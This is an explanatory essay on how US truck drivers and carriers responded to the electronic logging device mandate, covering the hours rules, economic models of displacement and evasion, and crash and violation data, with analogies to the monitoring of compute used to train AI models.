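# Compensating behaviour under mandated truck logging devices and its lessons for monitoring AI compute

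## What do truck logs and compute oversight record?

An electronic logging device (ELD) connects to a truck's engine and automatically records driving time. Since December 2017, US law has required most long-distance truck drivers to use one instead of a paper logbook. The devices help enforce the hours-of-service rules, the federal limits on how long commercial drivers may drive and work before resting, and so help prevent crashes by tired drivers. Governments have begun to consider, and have partly adopted, similar records for artificial intelligence that show who rents large amounts of computing power and how much of it they use. In both fields, those being monitored may change their behaviour in ways that undo some of the benefit. Trucking has almost nine years of experience with this problem.

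### The hours rules and the paper log

The Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated trucking, issued the first limits on drivers' hours in 1938. A year earlier, it had declared that nobody could drive safely without the chance to sleep about eight hours in 24, according to Levinson's *'Data Driven' Review* (2023), which reviews a book on truckers and surveillance by the sociologist Karen Levy. The National Academies' *Hours-of-Service Regulations* (2016) gives the limits two purposes, to cap the time a driver spends on the task and to leave room for sleep. From 1963 to 2003 the limits protected sleep poorly, because a driver could drive for 10 hours, rest for 8 and start again, which moved sleep to a different time of day in each 18-hour cycle.

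The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the agency now in charge, sets out the present limits in its *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations*. After 10 consecutive hours off duty, a freight driver may drive for at most 11 hours. All of that driving must fall within 14 consecutive hours of coming on duty, and a meal or a short nap does not stop the 14-hour clock. After 8 hours of driving, the driver must stop driving for at least 30 minutes. The driver also may not drive after 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or 70 hours in 8 days, until they have taken 34 consecutive hours off.

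Duty includes loading and unloading as well as driving, so delays at a warehouse can cost drivers money. Suppose a driver comes on duty at 6 a.m. and a warehouse takes five hours to unload the truck. The window still closes at 8 p.m., which leaves at most nine hours for driving instead of eleven. Carriers, the companies registered to haul freight, mostly pay long-distance drivers by the mile, as Levinson notes, and drivers often earn nothing while they wait at the loading dock. This gives the driver a clear reason to drive longer than the rules allow and falsify the log.

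Paper logs were easy to falsify. The driver marked each part of the day on a grid as driving, on duty but not driving, off duty, or in the sleeper berth, and an officer who doubted the grid had to find outside evidence against it. FMCSA (2015), the final rule that introduced the ELD requirement, described two cases from the agency's field reports. In one, a paper log showed legal hours and all the required breaks, but time-stamped toll receipts put the driver at least 500 miles from the logged location. In the other, a driver left Arkansas shortly before noon on a Saturday to make a delivery in California on Monday morning. The log showed 30 hours of driving with proper 10-hour rests, but satellite tracking of the truck showed 34 hours of driving with no stop longer than three hours.

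The agency's inspectors reported spending most of their enforcement time working out whether drivers had entered their driving time truthfully, which is the specific problem an ELD addresses.

### What the device records and what it leaves out

An ELD records the date, time, location, engine hours and miles, and identifies the driver, vehicle and carrier. It does so when the driver changes duty status, when the engine starts or stops, and at least once an hour while the truck is moving. The location is deliberately imprecise, accurate to about a mile during duty and about ten miles during authorised personal use. Under the 2015 rule, drivers and carriers can correct or annotate entries, but the device keeps the originals and does not let anyone shorten the driving time it recorded automatically.

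According to FMCSA's *FAQ*, the device must switch to "driving" by the time the truck reaches 5 miles per hour. It treats the truck as stopped once the speed has stayed at zero for three seconds. After five minutes without movement, it prompts the driver to confirm the status, and if the driver doesn't respond within a minute, it switches to "on duty, not driving".

The other three headings still depend on the driver. No sensor can detect whether a person in a parked truck is asleep, waiting for a dock or shifting pallets. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), the trade group for small trucking businesses and the chief opponent of the mandate, raised this problem during the rulemaking. It submitted sample logs in which drivers hid violations by entering a false status while parked, and argued that an ELD could miss up to 11 hours of illegal driving a day. FMCSA replied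 that the samples assumed drivers reported their driving time honestly on paper, which its inspectors knew many did not. It also pointed to the receipts, dispatch records and payroll records that carriers must keep, up to eight documents for each driver's day. Both sides had a point. The device closes the largest gap in the paper log by recording driving time automatically, but it leaves a smaller one because drivers can still enter a false status while parked.

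At the roadside, an officer can check the driver's log for the current day and the previous seven. The driver sends the file by a wireless link, Bluetooth or a USB stick, and if the transfer fails, the officer reads the same record on a screen or a printout. The record includes a graph of duty status for each day, with times, places and miles. The officer can also ask for any supporting documents in the cab. Easier access to the record did not necessarily improve inspections. According to Levinson's account of Levy's fieldwork, officers used to take the logbook through the window and study it away from the driver. With electronic logs, they went into the cab and had a more cooperative exchange with the driver, and inspections became fewer and weaker as a result.

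Of the data the logs omit, speed matters most for road safety. The rule's technical appendix, *Functional Requirements*, requires the device to read vehicle speed from the engine's control module to decide whether the truck is moving, yet FMCSA states that ELDs need not collect data on speed, braking or steering. An officer could calculate a truck's average speed from the miles between two hourly entries. That would reveal a truck that covered 78 miles in an hour, but not a driver who did 80 mph on the open road and then crawled through a city. Many carriers buy additional software that tracks speed continuously for their own purposes, but the file that goes to the officer need not include that data.

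OOIDA had argued to FMCSA that ELDs would increase the pressure on drivers to speed, and that the safety analysis ignored this. FMCSA answered that other regulations already required drivers to obey local traffic laws and prohibited carriers from scheduling runs that could only be made by speeding. This was correct about the law, but the agency gave no estimate in its reply of how much more drivers might speed once the device was recording their hours.

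### From statute to enforcement

FMCSA had issued a narrower rule in 2010 that would have required recorders only for carriers with serious hours violations. A federal appeals court struck it down in August 2011 because the agency had not addressed the risk that carriers would use the devices to harass drivers. Congress then passed a statute, enacted in July 2012, that ordered the agency to require ELDs for interstate drivers who had to keep logs. FMCSA published the final rule on 16 December 2015. It exempted some groups, including drivers of trucks from before model year 2000.

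The requirement took effect on 18 December 2017. *Highway to Headache* (2017), a staff report from the House Committee on Small Business, records that the agency announced a four-month grace period. Until 31 March 2018, officers would cite a driver who had no ELD but let the truck continue if the driver was within the hours limits. Since strict enforcement began on 1 April 2018, officers who find no device also order the driver off the road for 10 hours. Carriers that had already installed an older type of recorder, built to a looser 1988 standard, could keep it until 16 December 2019.

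These dates complicate any before-and-after comparison, because some large carriers had used electronic logs for years before the mandate, many small ones faced no serious penalty until April 2018, and others did not need a true ELD until the end of 2019. The mandate remains in force. In 2026 FMCSA dropped the requirement to keep the device's manual in the cab, citing the industry's long use of ELDs.

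### How the agency forecast 1,844 fewer crashes

FMCSA predicted that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. To get these numbers, it estimated the effect on violations and converted violations into crashes. The agency explained that it did not directly compare the crashes of trucks with and without recorders because crashes are so rare for an average truck that the data from the carriers it looked at could not yield a statistically significant result.

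The evidence on violations came from only five carriers with the older type of recorder, according to the OOIDA Foundation's *Review of FMCSA's Regulatory Evaluation of Electronic Logging Devices* (2016). Two had installed recorders because of their poor compliance ratings, and three had agreed to them in settlements to avoid fines. The baseline for the entire industry came from just three of the five carriers. Carriers with unusually bad records have more room to improve, so this sample probably overstates how much the typical carrier would improve.

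For the conversion FMCSA used what it called the Roadside Intervention Model, with data on 9.7 million inspections and other enforcement contacts between January 2005 and September 2007. As the OOIDA Foundation describes it, the model assigns a risk to each type of violation:

crash risk = crashes with that violation on record ÷ days that drivers drove with that violation

In outline, fewer days in violation, multiplied by that risk, give the number of crashes avoided.

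FMCSA pointed out that the model had passed peer review. The OOIDA Foundation, which was hardly neutral, objected that the model ignored who was at fault in a crash and never tied a crash to a particular breach of the hours rules. The foundation also raised a detail that is hard to dismiss. In the agency's own results, "form and manner" errors, meaning badly filled-in logs, carried a higher crash risk than driving past the 11th hour. These errors do not make drivers tired. They more likely indicate badly run carriers, which crash more often for many reasons, and a device that corrects the log would not remove those reasons.

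The economic case for the rule rested on paperwork savings, which exceeded its cost even without any reduction in crashes. At a 7 percent discount rate, FMCSA put the yearly cost at $1,836 million, the paperwork savings at $2,438 million and the safety benefit at $572 million. Most of the paperwork savings came from the value of drivers' time, for which, as the OOIDA Foundation complained, carriers generally did not pay. The crash forecast also holds only if drivers who stop breaking the hours rules otherwise drive exactly as before.

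### Compute as a measured quantity

In AI policy, "compute" means the computing power used to train and run AI models, commonly measured by the number of arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, training the kind of language model now in wide use takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. Someone who doesn't know the size of the model or its training text can instead estimate the total from the hardware. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and working at 40 percent of capacity for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

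The hardware route matters because many developers rent their chips from compute providers, companies that sell computing power, usually through the cloud. A provider can run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, as banks do, to record who a customer is and who ultimately owns or controls it. It can also monitor usage, recording how much compute the customer uses and in what pattern, without reading its code or data. Thousands of linked chips running steadily for weeks suggest the training of a large model, and demand that rises and falls with the working day suggests a service answering users, but the provider can't tell from either pattern what the model is for.

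Governments took an interest in compute because capability is hard to measure, and impossible to measure before a model exists. Chips are physical objects, a few firms make the most advanced ones, and a developer can estimate the operations in a training run before it starts. Models trained with more compute have also generally been more capable. This makes a reporting threshold appealing, and some AI laws now set an amount of compute above which a workload or model triggers legal duties. However, compute is only a rough guide to capability and harm. Better training methods achieve the same capability with fewer operations, and a small model built for a dangerous purpose may do more harm than a much larger one built for a harmless purpose.

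Truck logs record driving hours as a proxy for crashes, and compute oversight records computing operations as a proxy for dangerous AI. The law relies on these proxies because it cannot count the harm in advance. Hours are a rough measure, since a driver can be exhausted in the fourth hour or alert in the twelfth. A rough proxy might still work well enough if the people being monitored behaved as before, but they can change their behaviour in response to what is counted.

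### Three kinds of compensating behaviour

Compensating behaviour is any change a monitored party makes that offsets the intended effect of the monitoring. It covers displacement, evasion and selection effects, which need different remedies.

Displacement is a shift of the risky or forbidden activity to a behaviour, place or time that is not monitored. A driver who can no longer work extra hours may speed to cover the same miles in less time, and that driver's log can still be entirely accurate. The University of Arkansas summarises research by Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller which found that, after the mandate, carriers with a single truck had fewer hours violations but more violations for unsafe driving.

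A party evades monitoring when it continues the monitored activity but hides it or falsifies the record. For example, a driver who logs three hours of unloading as off duty still works as much as before, but the recorded weekly total is three hours too low.

A selection effect occurs when monitoring changes who takes part, by driving some parties out or drawing others in. The House Committee on Small Business reported that, before the mandate began, representatives of small trucking firms predicted its cost would put many of those firms out of business. About 90 percent of trucking companies ran fewer than six trucks, and many of the largest already had the devices, so the new expense fell mainly on small firms. Closures would lower the industry's crash rate if the firms that closed had been more dangerous than average, and raise it if they had been safer, even if no driver's behaviour changed.

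## Why would monitoring one behaviour change another?

Economists usually assume that people deciding whether to break a rule weigh what they would gain against the penalty they risk. In Gary Becker's 1968 model, a person breaks a rule when the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the probability of getting caught. To take invented figures, suppose a truck driver can earn an extra $50 by driving past the hours limit, and the penalty is $1,000. If officers catch the driver on 2 percent of such days, the expected penalty is $20 and the extra driving pays. If an ELD raises the probability to 10 percent, the expected penalty is $100 and the driver is better off stopping at the limit.

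An ELD doesn't change the fine for speeding or the probability of being caught. But it may increase the gain from speeding, because a driver who has lost an hour and a half of driving time has miles to make up.

### Jobs with several tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. One of its examples is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

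In the model, the worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The employer gains B₁ from a little more of the measured task and B₂ from a little more of the unmeasured one. If the measurement is accurate, the best reward for the measured task simplifies to

reward = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

C₁₂ is how much harder the unmeasured task becomes for the worker when they do more of the measured one, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as they do more of it. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured work the employer loses for each extra unit of measured work. The formula therefore subtracts the side effect from the direct benefit. If cutting illegal driving by one hour prevents 10 units of harm but leads to speeding that causes 4, the incentive should reflect the net benefit of 6.

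The same calculation applies when a regulator penalises illegal hours instead of rewarding legal ones. It would also apply to an AI developer whose compute is recorded but whose other methods are not. The ratio can also be negative. A rested driver may find it easier to be patient and keep to the speed limit. Enforcing the hours rules would then improve both behaviours, so the incentive should be stronger than the direct benefit alone would justify. We can't tell from the theory which effect is larger for truck drivers.

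In an extreme case, it is best to offer no incentive. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but has no good way to measure courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless without some of that care, and the builder has limited attention. Any bonus for punctuality then draws all the builder's attention away from care. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed fee works better, because builders who gain nothing from favouring either task will divide their attention as the homeowner asks. Trucking is less extreme, because drivers value their own lives and can be fined for speeding.

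Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a statewide test. Giving out the answers was evasion, whereas neglecting to teach creative thinking would have been displacement.

### A driver's choice of speed

A simple model shows when a driver would respond to shorter hours by speeding. Suppose the driver earns w dollars a mile and drives for h hours at an average speed of v, so that the day's income is w·h·v. Let U(w·h·v) be the value the driver places on that income. Speed also has an hourly cost, c(v), which covers fuel, strain, fines and the risk of a crash, and each extra mile per hour adds more to this cost than the one before. Once an ELD enforces the limit, h is fixed and the driver can choose only v, to maximise

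U(w·h·v) − h·c(v)

At the best speed, going slightly faster adds exactly as much cost as value. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero and dividing by h gives

w·U′(w·h·v) = c′(v)

The left side is the value of the extra pay from driving one mile per hour faster for an hour, and the right side is the extra cost.

If h falls, the driver earns less at the old speed. If a dollar matters more at lower incomes, the left side rises and the driver speeds up until the two sides are equal again. But if U is linear, a dollar is worth the same at any income, so the left side doesn't change and the driver keeps to the old speed and accepts lower pay. Pay by the mile is therefore not enough by itself to make drivers speed up when they lose hours. Each further dollar they lose must also matter more to them than the last.

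Suppose a driver used to falsify a paper log and drive 12.5 hours a day at 60 mph, covering 750 miles. If an ELD limits driving to 11 hours, the driver covers 660 miles at the same speed. To recover the lost 90 miles, the driver would have to average 68.2 mph.

Suppose U is logarithmic, so that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, and c(v) = kv²/2, where k is a constant. The condition becomes 1/(h·v) = k·v, so the best speed is proportional to 1/√h. The new speed is 60 × √(12.5/11), or about 64 mph, and the driver covers 704 miles and recovers about half of the loss. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

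| Value of an extra dollar | Cost of speed | New speed | Miles in 11 hours | Share of lost miles recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same at any income | Any rising cost | 60 mph | 660 | None |
| Halves when income doubles | Quadratic, starting at 50 mph | 61 mph | 673 | 14% |
| Halves when income doubles | Quadratic, starting at zero | 64 mph | 704 | 48% |
| Falls to an eighth when income doubles | Quadratic, starting at zero | 66 mph | 726 | 74% |

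The last row might describe an owner-operator, a driver who owns the truck, with a loan payment due every month.

None of these drivers recovers all the lost miles, and no driver in this model would. A driver who did would earn the same income as before, so an extra dollar would be worth the same, but at the higher speed each extra mile per hour would have a larger downside. That driver would be better off slowing down a little.

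Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that an employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by removing the reward for whatever competes with it. A carrier could remove the financial reward for speeding by paying drivers by the hour, because their income would then no longer depend on v.

Drivers would still have deadlines, which can make even a driver with a linear U speed up. Suppose a customer expects a load 720 miles away by the end of the day. The driver used to make the trip in 12 hours at 60 mph and now has 11, which requires about 65.5 mph. If arriving late would mean losing the customer, the driver may choose to go that fast and recover every lost mile. The hours rules also create deadlines. A driver with 50 minutes left and a truck stop 55 miles ahead must average 66 mph to park there legally. With a paper log, the driver could have arrived a few minutes late and written down an earlier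 time. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2019), in *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, suggested that drivers at small carriers seemed to drive less safely after the mandate because of lost productivity.

### Safer cars and faster drivers

The best-known claim of compensating behaviour on the road comes from a 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, which examined safety features that the US government had made mandatory for cars in the mid to late 1960s. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, these included seat belts for all occupants, an energy-absorbing steering column, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. In the speed equation, such features lower c′(v) because a crash hurts the driver less, so driving faster adds less expected harm. An ELD works on the other side of the equation by making extra income more valuable. Both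 effects could occur at once if a truck driver who feels better rested also sees speed as less dangerous.

Engineering studies had implied that highway deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the mandatory safety features. Peltzman argued that these studies ignored the safety equipment people would have bought anyway and the extra risks that better-protected drivers took, and that together these cancelled nearly all of the benefit. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and non-fatal accidents increased. Peltzman's most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate".

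Most later work contradicts Peltzman's findings. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to his broad fatality rates and poor proxy measures. When Robertson removed the proxies and accounted for motorcycles, the same kind of model suggested that regulation had reduced deaths. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles and linked the federal standards to some 37,000 fewer deaths. The regulated cars were also involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, the opposite of Peltzman's result. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, did find some offsetting, but the engineering gains far outweighed it.

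Seat-belt laws allow a cleaner test, because US states adopted them at different times. Belts protect people in the car but not pedestrians, so if drivers with belts take more risks, pedestrian deaths should rise. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found no significant support for this. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended the data to 1983–2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among vehicle occupants, and in the main estimates deaths among pedestrians and cyclists did not change. But when Anderson and colleagues gave populous states more weight, upgrading from a weaker law to a stronger one was associated with more deaths outside the car in three of four versions of the analysis.

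Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, are more sympathetic to Peltzman. They note that crash tests and police accident reports suggest belts cut deaths by 40 to 60 percent, whereas studies of whole states find about 10 percent. They attribute the gap to methods that ignore how drivers adjust and look only at people who crashed. But some of the gap may arise even if nobody drives differently. If a law persuades an extra 20 people in 100 to wear a belt, and belts halve the risk of death, deaths would fall by roughly 10 percent. Earlier work by Winston, Maheshri and a colleague, which the paper cites, is better evidence for Peltzman. In that work, riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes.

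Drivers probably compensate for safer cars, but this usually offsets much less than the full safety benefit. The finding is only a loose guide to trucking, because a seat belt doesn't reduce a driver's income, while an ELD takes paid miles away from anyone who used to exceed the hours limit. Truckers could well be under more pressure to compensate.

### The cost of switching methods

In a customs case from the Philippines, displacement seems to have cancelled the gain entirely. *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang, 2008) studies a programme in which private firms inspected goods from nine Asian countries and territories before they left for the Philippines. The inspections were meant to stop importers from understating the goods' value to pay less duty. Shipments worth less than $5,000 were exempt, so some importers split large shipments into small batches or declared a value just under the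 limit. In 1990 the government lowered the limit without warning, to $2,500 in May and $500 in November.

Yang used a difference-in-differences comparison, measuring the change in affected imports against the change over the same period in imports from the rest of the world, which needed no inspection. Relative to those other imports, the share of affected imports arriving in shipments worth between $500 and $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points. But the share going to export processing zones, where licensed manufacturers could import materials without duty or inspection, rose by 2.7 points. Yang could not reject the possibility that total duty avoidance had stayed the same. Over 15 months, the government gained an estimated $24.6 million but spent or lost $61.4 million through extra inspections and missing duties, a net loss of $36.8 million.

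Some of this shift may have been legal, since a manufacturer could move into a zone and qualify for the exemption. Importers might also have wanted to avoid inspection delays more than duties. Yang answered that the shift was larger for goods with higher tariffs, which a wish to save time would not explain.

Yang's model of the choice is useful well beyond customs. Suppose an importer would owe duty D and smuggles a share s of its goods. Its net gain is

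D·s − γ·s² − F

where γ sets how fast the risks and bribes grow with the share smuggled, and F is a fixed cost, such as setting up a front company. The best share is D/(2γ), which yields a gain of D²/(4γ) − F. Stricter enforcement raises γ for one method only.

In an example with invented costs, an importer owes $100,000. The old method has γ = $100,000 and no fixed cost, so the importer smuggles 50 percent of its goods and gains $25,000. Enforcement then doubles γ, which cuts the gain to $12,500. Another method, with γ = $80,000 and a fixed cost of F = $10,000, yields $21,250. That is less than the old method yielded before enforcement but more than it yields now, so the importer switches and smuggles 62.5 percent, more than at the start. An importer owing only $50,000 would lose money on the alternative, so it stays with the old method and halves its smuggling to 12.5 percent.

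Enforcement in this example works on the small importer and backfires on the large one. Yang's data fit this pattern, with more displacement among products that had high tariffs and high import volumes. If the same model applies to trucking, different kinds of compensating behaviour should attract different drivers. Any driver can speed a little without preparation. Finding a device that falsifies records or registering a new company takes money or effort upfront, so these methods should appeal mainly to drivers who do the most illegal driving.

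### Benefits that spread

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder to commit, such as better locks or lighting. Of 574 checks for side effects, 26 percent found signs of displacement. Another 27 percent found the opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime also fell among places, times, targets or offences that the measure did not cover.

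Diffusion can happen because offenders don't know exactly where the extra risk ends, or because they decide that offending is no longer worth the effort. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* describes a street prostitution market in London where many of the women gave up the trade after street closures and intensive policing, with little sign that they moved elsewhere. New identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no rise in the other crimes that fraudsters might have turned to. ELDs could spread benefits too, if officers use the time they save on deciphering paper logs to check for bad brakes and speeding.

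The average combines results that differ by type of displacement. Nearly half of the checks in the center's breakdown looked at whether crime moved to another place, and there diffusion was more common than displacement, at 37 percent against 23. The other 300 checks looked at whether offenders changed their timing, targets, methods or type of offence, and displacement appeared in 28 percent of them and diffusion in 17 percent. This second group is more relevant to trucking, where speeding to make up for lost hours is a change of offence and falsifying an electronic log is a change of method. *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) borrows the idea of offence displacement from criminology to explain how drivers responded to ELDs.

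These percentages are rough. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*, reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and many of the studies had designs too weak for a confident answer. Offenders may also have moved to crimes that nobody counted. In the 13 studies of movement between places where researchers could compare sizes, displacement was on average smaller than the gain.

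The center says displacement is more likely when offenders want money, already know another way to get it and have an opportunity close by. A long-distance trucker who loses paid hours meets all three conditions, since every driver knows how to speed and can do it on the job. A casual shoplifter who finds new security at the local supermarket meets few of them and will probably stop.

### When displacement is partial, complete or absent

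Displacement should not occur when the unmonitored behaviour can't make up for what the monitoring took away. A driver on hourly pay with no deadline has no need to make up lost miles, and one whose truck is limited to 62 mph can make up few of them by speeding. Displacement should not occur either when related offences also become more likely to be detected, or when people overestimate how much is monitored.

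Displacement is naturally partial when the substitute's drawbacks grow the more someone uses it, as they do with speeding. Complete displacement requires a stronger condition, such as a fixed target, like a delivery time, that the person will meet almost no matter what, or an alternative that is cheap to use once someone has paid to set it up. With that kind of alternative, the forbidden activity can even grow, as it did for the large importer in the example.

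A driver who speeds up to recover only part of the lost miles can still cancel the safety benefit. The driver in the earlier example speeds up from 60 to 64 mph and covers 704 miles instead of 750. If the risk of a crash per mile rises with the square of speed, each mile becomes about 14 percent riskier while the driver covers 6 percent fewer of them, so expected crashes rise by about 7 percent. Better rest would have to make each mile about 6 percent safer to bring expected crashes back to their original level.

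## Did electronic logs make trucking safer?

Drivers broke the hours rules much less often after the mandate, but researchers have not found the drop in crashes that FMCSA forecast. Some results suggest that crashes rose among the smallest carriers. That rise is less certain than the improvement in compliance, because freight demand boomed in 2018 and small carriers differ from large ones in other ways besides how they kept logs.

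Most of the evidence on the first months comes from Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller, who released a working paper in January 2019 and published an article in the *Journal of Operations Management* in 2021. They also summarised their results in *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* for the trade magazine MHL News. The three versions give somewhat different numbers, partly because they compare different dates.

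### Comparing small carriers with large ones

The team used about 4 million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from 1 January 2017 to 1 September 2018. A crash is recordable if someone dies or needs medical treatment away from the scene, or if a vehicle needs a tow. According to Overdrive's *Study*, the inspections covered 224,878 interstate carriers that haul freight for hire.

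The researchers split these 20 months at the two dates when enforcement changed. They call the grace period from 18 December 2017 to 31 March 2018 "light enforcement", and the period from 1 April 2018 to the end of the data "strict enforcement".

Comparing these periods alone would credit the mandate with everything else that changed, including the weather and the economy. The team therefore used difference-in-differences, with a few large carriers as the comparison group. Lockridge (2022), in *ELD Mandate*, describes seven large carriers that had used the devices since the early or middle 2000s, while the University of Arkansas counts eight. The mandate required almost nothing new of them, so whatever happened to them in 2018 probably had other causes. In ratio form, the calculation is

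effect of mandate = (after ÷ before, small carriers) ÷ (after ÷ before, large carriers)

It gives the right answer only if, without the mandate, small carriers' figures would have changed in the same proportion as large carriers' figures.

Small carriers had more to change. In 2015, carriers with fewer than 20 trucks ran about a third of the for-hire trucks on the road but received 60 percent of the hours violations, according to Overdrive's *Stoking the log fires*. That is about three times as many violations per truck as larger carriers received.

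### Hours violations

The trade-magazine article counts "intentional" hours violations, such as a false log, a missing log or driving past the daily limit. Before the mandate, officers found such violations in 10.6 percent of their inspections of independent owner-operators. The share fell to 8.0 percent under light enforcement and 6.0 percent under strict enforcement, a total drop of 43 percent. The University of Arkansas reports the same total drop for the published article.

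In the working paper, the rate for large carriers hardly changed, falling 12 percent, from 0.85 to 0.75 percent. Dividing the owner-operators' change by this one gives a fall of about 36 percent relative to large carriers.

Counting only intentional violations was sensible. Before ELDs, the vast majority of hours-of-service citations were for badly filled-in logs, and Lockridge notes that these have virtually disappeared. Including them would have made the improvement look larger, even though fewer paperwork errors don't make drivers less tired.

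Most of the improvement is probably real, although officers may also have been catching a smaller share of violations. A driver can still enter a false status while parked, and Levy's fieldwork suggested that officers inspected electronic logs less thoroughly than paper ones. Some drivers also tampered with their devices. Carriers cited for tampering had a nearly 56 percent higher crash rate (Garner-Bunch 2026, *CVSA study links ELD tampering to nearly 56% higher crash rate*), so the hours missing from the logs may be among the more dangerous ones. But the device records driving time automatically, which removes the easiest way to cheat. Scott also told FreightWaves that there was evidence of lost productivity (*Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*), and drivers who could carry on as before would not have lost any.

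Compliance was also incomplete. Owner-operators' violation rate levelled off at 5 to 6 percent, which MHL News attributes to how rarely officers inspect any one driver. Drivers can still gain by breaking the hours limit if the chance of getting caught is low enough.

FMCSA's figures suggest that part of the improvement was later lost. FreightWaves reported that officers found at least one hours violation in 1.19 percent of driver inspections in December 2017 and 0.52 percent in November 2018. By December 2021 the share had risen to about 0.77 percent, according to FreightWaves' *DOT*, which describes a government report to Congress. These percentages are far below the study's because they cover carriers of every size and apparently leave out some offences that the study counted. They also come from single months, so the rise could be noise. The December 2021 rate was still about a third lower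 than when the mandate began.

### Unsafe driving

From January to early September 2017, officers recorded an average of 248 unsafe-driving violations a week by independent owner-operators. These violations include speeding, following too closely and improper lane changes. The average rose to 356 over the same months of 2018. MHL News reported an increase of 43.4 percent, compared with 18.6 percent at carriers with two to six trucks and 6.5 percent at large carriers.

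The relative rise in unsafe driving was about 35 percent for owner-operators (1.434 ÷ 1.065) and about 11 percent for carriers with two to six trucks (1.186 ÷ 1.065). Owner-operators, who had cut their hours violations sharply, also had the largest rise in unsafe driving.

The team attributes this rise to displacement. Balthrop described a driver who sees 20 minutes remaining on the dashboard and now has a strong reason to rush.

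More formal estimates were somewhat lower than 35 percent. In the working paper, the mandate raised owner-operators' unsafe-driving violations by 23.4 to 33.3 percent and their speeding violations by 23 to 31 percent, according to Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn’t reduced crashes, study reveals*. The University of Arkansas gives the published article's estimate as a 26 percent rise at single-truck carriers.

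The result also depends on which large carriers are used for comparison. In the working paper's simple averages, violations rose by 35 percent at owner-operators, 6 percent at carriers with 101 to 1,000 trucks, and 12 percent at those with more than 1,000. Relative to the largest carriers, the rise at owner-operators was only about 21 percent. A comparison group of seven or eight firms is also risky, because if one of them had installed cameras or speed limiters in 2018, its numbers could have shifted the estimate for all small carriers.

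The hours result is a share of inspections, so extra inspections don't automatically raise it, whereas the unsafe-driving result is a weekly count, which can rise because drivers behave worse, because there are more drivers, or because police stop more trucks. The whole increase was 108 recorded violations a week across the United States. Most speeding is never recorded, so a modest change in policing could noticeably affect the count.

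The team adjusted for the number of inspections at carriers of each size. This helps, but it could also hide part of the deterioration in driving that they were looking for. Officers often inspect a truck because they have just seen it speeding, so worse driving leads to more inspections.

### Crashes

Across all the carriers in the working paper, the average number of crashes went from 1,717 a week before the mandate to 1,912 under light enforcement and 1,703 under strict enforcement. The jump in the middle is weak evidence of anything, since light enforcement ran from December to March, when roads are icy. Comparing carriers of different sizes is more useful. Overdrive gives these weekly averages from before the mandate and after strict enforcement began:

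| Trucks in carrier | Crashes before | Crashes after | Change in crashes | Change in unsafe-driving violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (owner-operators) | 154 | 160 | +3.9% | +35% |
| 2 to 6 | 242 | 247 | +2.1% | +17.5% |
| 7 to 20 | 254 | 261 | +2.8% | +11% |
| 21 to 100 | 373 | 369 | −1.1% | +14% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 374 | 361 | −3.5% | +6% |
| More than 1,000 | 244 | 240 | −1.6% | +12% |

Crashes rose slightly in every size group of carriers with 20 trucks or fewer and fell slightly in every group of larger carriers. The small carriers went from 650 to 668 crashes a week and the larger ones from 991 to 970, so crashes at small carriers rose about 5 percent relative to those at larger ones. If crashes were independent of one another, chance would rarely produce a gap that wide. But a snowstorm or a surge in orders affects thousands of trucks at once, so the true margin of error is larger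 than it would be for independent crashes.

MHL News reports a rise of 11.6 percent for owner-operators, much bigger than the 3.9 percent in the table. It also reports roughly the same pattern at carriers with two to six trucks and a slight, statistically insignificant fall at large carriers. Lockridge reports a 9 percent rise for carriers with two to 20 trucks. The 11.6 percent figure compares January to early September 2018 with the same months of 2017, whereas the 3.9 percent figure compares five months of 2018 with nearly all of 2017. Matching the seasons is the better method, but the 2018 data then include three months of light enforcement, when some small carriers still had no device.

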